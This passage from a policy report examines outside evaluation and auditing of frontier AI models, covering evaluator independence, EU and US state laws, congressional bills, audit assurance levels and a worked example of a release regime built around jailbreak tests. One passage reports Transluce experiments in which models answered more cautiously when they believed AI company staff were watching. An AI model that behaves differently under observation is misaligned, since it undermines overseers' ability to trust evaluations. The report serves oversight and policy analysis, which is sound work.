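Accenture's role at Anthropic seems to break the first condition if its other business with the company is significant. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be compatible with that condition, because it rewards a correct report whether its findings favor the developer or not. A flat fee also satisfies the rule on pay. But if the developer can end the contract after a critical report, the evaluator's future income still depends on what it finds.

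The fourth condition covers evaluators, so it would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, which concerned the company's own employees. The right to speak privately with staff is of little use if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking. Developers could promise in advance not to punish good-faith answers to an evaluator's questions, and let someone outside management decide whether an employee had acted in good faith.

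The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Members helped to write it, and adoption is voluntary. Under AEF-1, SecureBio asks for a model close to the one the public will use and for a version without safety filters. It discloses its funding and conflicts of interest, chooses its own methods, and reports which model configurations it tested and for how long. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not poor results. SecureBio also reports whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

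SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps a set of questions it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do worse on those than on the questions it has shared. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

The standard can expose bad terms but can't prevent them. AEF-1 says evaluators often need at least 20 business days, far more than SecureBio had with Astra. SecureBio's disclosure lets readers give the result less weight, but OpenAI still released the model on its own schedule. The Forum acknowledges that such conditions need enforcement as well as wider adoption.

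Even the evaluators who drafted the conditions have had to accept less. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, and several of Transluce's leaders signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that appear to fall short of the letter's conditions on access and publication, though it might have learned nothing if it had refused.

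## Do outside findings change anything, and what would make them binding?

An outside evaluator can publish a serious problem and the developer can still do nothing about it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how often companies respond. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something developers' own safety frameworks treat as a possible hazard.

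Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific public response in proportion to the risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the outside finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

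The 86% measures missing documentation, so the share of findings that companies ignored may be much smaller. A company may fix a flaw quietly because describing the fix would help attackers, or because its own staff had already found it. If companies publicly credit outsiders for half of the fixes that outside findings prompt, they acted on about 28% of the findings instead of 14%. If they credit one fix in five, they acted on about 70%. The newest findings were also less than four months old when the study came out. But a documented fix may not work, so even 14% could overstate the share of problems that companies solved.

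Some outside findings have led to quick fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had closed them within one business day. Outsiders can't always confirm a repair, though. The public has only OpenAI's word that the fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak works.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules could make companies respond more consistently. These rules would cover access, company responses, repairs, checks on those repairs and follow-up.

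### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | Must the developer publish results? | Must outsiders test? | How often? | Who chooses them? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | Before release, with reports on the most capable models normally updated every six months | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
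| California's SB 53 | Yes, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | With each new or substantially modified model | The developer, if it uses any | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No annual audit | Much as in California | The developer, if it uses any | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, including a redacted audit report | Yes, an audit of compliance | Every year | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
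| White House Accord | No | Yes, an auditor or evaluator | Not stated | The company | Nothing |

The EU has the strongest rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way.

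The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model before release unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and give outside evaluators free access for research. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code also requires tests to be valid and reproducible.

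Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The EU's rules therefore do more to inform regulators than to correct selective publication.

California relies more on public disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 makes developers publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state whether outsiders took part, but the law doesn't require them to involve outsiders. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young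 auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left them out of the final law, which took effect in January 2026.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and describes mandatory outside audits as an Illinois addition. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports instead that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. In both accounts, only Illinois requires an audit every year.

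The Illinois law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. State officials receive the full version, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

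The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law and follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. The audit's main weakness is that a company with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that made precise promises. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

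None of these laws makes a developer publish its ordinary capability scores. It can still announce five favourable coding benchmarks and omit five others.

### The Accord and the private testing framework

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

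On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held the first committee meeting, in the words of the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

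A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing their findings. These steps could still become binding, since the Accord's text accepts that it may make sense to make them law as the technology develops.

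The US government also tests models itself, under rules it hasn't published. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

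Outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what counts as a bad result. Any good reasons for hiding the questions in a hacking test don't apply to the procedure. A small developer that doesn't know the procedure can't prepare for it, while larger rivals can ask officials in person. Calling the tests "voluntary" is also misleading. The government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so a company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing a test.

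### Three bills before Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives in summer 2026. One included outside audits, but none of the eleven had reached a floor vote by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

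The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on private, independent verification organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. It would also hold developers liable for harm to others caused by their models' unintended actions.

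The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the limits on access that companies now negotiate, since a developer couldn't choose a friendlier evaluator or keep internal models out of the tests. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

The Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That isn't enough to pass a contested bill alone, because ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. The SAFE AI Act has one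 Republican backer so far, and the other two bills have none.

### How much confidence can an audit give?

A law that requires "an audit" does not specify how deep the auditor has to look. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by researchers from universities, evaluators and policy groups, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deep an audit goes.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
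|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of particular systems, that relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions left unchecked, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
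| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that a model passed a stated test but would have trouble knowing whether the company had left out a worse result from another team. An AAL-2 auditor could interview staff and inspect records to look for such a result. It would take an AAL-4 audit to be confident that the company had not hidden a whole model or falsified its records, and nobody yet knows how to conduct one.

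Audits also go out of date. OpenAI released four generations of its main model in 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, so a yearly report could describe systems that few people still use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodically reviewing what changes slowly, such as management, reviewing the system again after a new release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring what changes fastest, such as the API's behaviour. Auditors would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them changed.

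The auditors also need oversight, so the proposal recommends a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the accountants who audit US public companies. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation for careless work.

NIST has begun to build a smaller part of such a system. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, tests models on data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers can contribute original datasets, and NIST reports how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with rivals under the same scoring rules. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

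NIST, rather than the developer, picks the questions and settings, but developers still decide whether to submit a model. If they could submit several versions and publicise only one result, best-of-N selection would return, so a compulsory programme would have to limit the number of submissions or publish all their results. NIST warns that results on its few early datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing them doesn't mean the government endorses a product.

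### One release under a strict regime

A law could combine the stricter parts of these proposals. Before the final tests of a new model, the developer would register a plan with an oversight body. The plan would identify the exact version, list the tests that will decide the release, fix the settings and number of attempts, and state which results would stop the release. As with registered drug trials, outsiders would know that a test existed even if the developer disliked the result.

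In one of the tests, evaluators make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous biological advice past the safeguards. The developer may release the model only if the evaluators can be confident that the true success rate is below 2%. The oversight body chooses two teams of evaluators by lottery from an accredited list and pays them from a common fund. The teams have 20 business days.

They succeed 31 times, a rate of 3.1%, so the developer can't release the model. The developer then spends ten business days improving its filter. Because it could have tuned the filter to the old attempts, the evaluators write 1,000 new ones. Eight succeed. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attempts of this kind is probably no higher than 1.6%. The second test takes another ten business days, and the model passes.

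On release day the public can read about both tests, including the failure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving the full report to the developer and the oversight body. A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. Anonymous totals across many evaluations would show which failures recur.

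Three months later the developer switches to a cheaper filter. The plan requires a new test after this kind of change, and the evaluators now succeed 35 times in 1,000, up from eight. The rise is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Approval lapses for the new filter, and the developer has to restore the old one. The evaluators confirm that it works as before, and the oversight body publishes the finding, the fix and the check. Short automated tests, run every day from ordinary accounts, would help catch a developer that changed the filter without telling anyone.

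### Cost, immature science and too few evaluators

The tests in this example would delay release by 40 business days, or eight weeks, if outside evaluators couldn't start until the model was finished. That is most of the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Evaluators could shorten the delay by starting on earlier checkpoints, and a minor update could get a lighter review. An urgent security fix should be released first and tested afterwards, because waiting would leave users exposed. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which could pay for embedded evaluators and repeated tests with a tiny part of their budgets. Small developers would need help from a common fund.

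Developers prefer a more flexible approach. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. Fixed triggers will sometimes require an unnecessary test, but a company that is allowed to skip a test has the strongest motive to do so when it expects a bad result.

A harder problem is that evaluators often can't say what a result means. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to show that results apply much beyond the tested settings. The International Network's guide for outside evaluators reflects this difficulty. It covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks, but not tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, or of how much they help a human user. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

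The 2% limit in the example may give little protection, because an attacker who finds one method that always works can keep using it even if the average success rate is low. Models may also treat testers differently. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes experiments in which Transluce kept the task the same but changed who a model believed it was talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed it was talking to AI company staff, though the average effect was small.

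TechNet, an industry coalition, raised a related objection to the Illinois law, saying it would make private auditors form "highly subjective determinations". That is a good reason not to write today's benchmarks and pass marks into a statute, but a weaker reason to postpone all outside checks. Even without a mature science of AI risk, an auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it claimed to run, left out a bad result, or fixed a flaw it promised to fix. A law could require those checks now and let a regulator set and revise safety limits as the measurements improve.

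There may also be too few auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites forecasts that about 30 models will exceed the state laws' computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If each model needed two teams for 30 working days, 30 models would occupy about eight teams for a year, and 200 would occupy about 55.

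Eight teams seem achievable, but 55 would require training that has barely begun. A fixed future date helps because people can train for jobs they know will exist, and Illinois gives them until 2028. The companies that signed the Accord gave themselves four weeks from the December 3 meeting, so they will probably compete for the same few evaluators or hire less specialised firms.

### False assurance, leaked secrets and firms outside the rules

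Some critics think evaluation could make matters worse. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies proceed until someone proves a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it is safe. It adds that the greatest risks may arise during development, before most evaluations take place, and that the UK AI Security Institute says its own tests are not comprehensive safety assessments.

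This is a strong argument against a regime in which a model goes on sale unless an evaluator objects. It applies less to the MONITOR Act, under which developers can't release a model without approval, or to the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal use. But moving the burden of proof doesn't improve the tests. If they can't detect a danger, a licence based on them will also give false comfort. Approvals should therefore state what evaluators did not test, and expire when the system changes. For a danger that nobody can measure, a regulator may have to limit what developers build or how they use it, instead of asking for another test.

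Outside testing can also leak the developer's or the tester's secrets, a risk that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) addresses. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that lists the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them. A regulator could use it to require secure rooms for work on model weights and ordinary accounts for simple tests.

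Secrecy rules can also let companies publish selectively, because a company can call an embarrassing finding confidential. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. Developers therefore shouldn't have the last word on them, and an oversight body that holds the full report could settle disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a guarantee that developers can't block the findings.

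Finally, rules may burden the companies that follow them and miss the rest. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and many of the 857 were probably too weak to need much testing.

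According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. Revenue thresholds leave larger gaps than geography does. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the Illinois audit however capable its model is, and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. A threshold based on measured capability would cover such a model, but someone would have to test it first.

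Many models from developers the rules don't cover have downloadable weights, so a government institute can test them without the developer's permission. Testing can't prevent a model's release, and the institute can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But it could limit the harm by warning the public, barring government agencies from buying services that use the model, and requiring companies that host it to add safeguards.
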